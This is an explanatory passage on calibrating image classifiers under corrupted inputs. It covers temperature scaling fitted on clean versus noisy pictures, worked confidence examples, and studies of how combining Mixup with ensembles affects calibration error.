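Temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures corrects too little on noisy ones. Fitting the temperature on corrupted validation pictures can fix this, but it can also make the network underconfident on clean pictures. Suppose a two-class network's raw outputs differ by 4 on every picture, so its confidence is always 98 percent, and it is right on 98 percent of clean pictures and 73 percent of noisy ones. A temperature of 4 lowers its confidence to 73 percent, which matches its accuracy on noisy pictures but is 25 points below its accuracy on clean ones.

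Fitting one temperature on an equal mixture of clean and noisy pictures doesn't solve this, because the best temperature, about 2.2, gives a confidence of 0.86 everywhere. The ECE on the mixture is zero, but the confidence is about 12 points too low on clean pictures and 13 points too high on noisy ones. Separate temperatures for each noise level would work if the user could tell how noisy a new picture is, for example from the camera's exposure settings.

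With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change how predictions rank by uncertainty, so it improves only calibration. Tuning that combines several signals, as Kalita and Singh's did, can improve the ranking, but nearly all of their gain depended on having labelled examples of the relevant corruption.

Intervals involve the same trade. Calibrating the example neuron on noisy inputs restored its coverage, but clean inputs then get the wide intervals too.

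Krishnan and Tickoo choose the temperature on clean images with their own loss, so they need no corrupted data. At severity 5, this lowered the mean-field network's average ECE from 0.239 to 0.159 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.119 to 0.080 on ImageNet. For the plain CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the ECE only from 0.315 to 0.277, again less than ordinary temperature scaling did.

### Combining ensembles with altered training data

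Ensembles and altered training pictures can each improve calibration, but Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* that using them together can worsen it. They used Mixup, which blends two training pictures and their labels, so that a picture might be 70 percent cat and 30 percent dog. On clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pictures, Mixup made dropout, deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble (a kind of ensemble that needs less computation) more accurate but worse calibrated.

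Mixup lowers each network's confidence, and averaging the networks' predictions lowers it further, because the highest probability in an average can never exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. Suppose each member is right 80 percent of the time with an average confidence of 0.75. If the ensemble is right 84 percent of the time, its average confidence is at most 0.75, so the gap between accuracy and confidence grows from 5 points to at least 9. Averaging helps when noise has made the members overconfident, which is one reason ensembles do well on corrupted photographs.

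Wen and colleagues address this problem by applying Mixup only to classes where the network's confidence exceeds its accuracy on validation pictures. On clean pictures, this reduced BatchEnsemble's ECE more than fivefold compared with ordinary Mixup and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Under strong corruption the models tend to become overconfident, so the underconfidence that does harm on clean pictures could be useful there. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) gives each ensemble member a different kind of altered picture, along with some unaltered ones, and reports better accuracy and calibration on both familiar and shifted data. So the harm isn't inevitable, and it seems to depend on whether the alterations make the members underconfident.

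Combining two kinds of altered training pictures can also improve accuracy without improving calibration. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis added their noise term to AugMix, which trains on blends of rotated, shifted and recoloured versions of a picture. In all their comparisons, the combination was more accurate on corrupted pictures than either method alone. It had the lowest calibration error in only five of the eight cases in their table, although they say it did in nearly all. For a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, adding the noise term to AugMix raised average accuracy over all corruptions from 63.2 to 66.6 percent, but it also raised calibration error from 2.7 to 5.5 percent.
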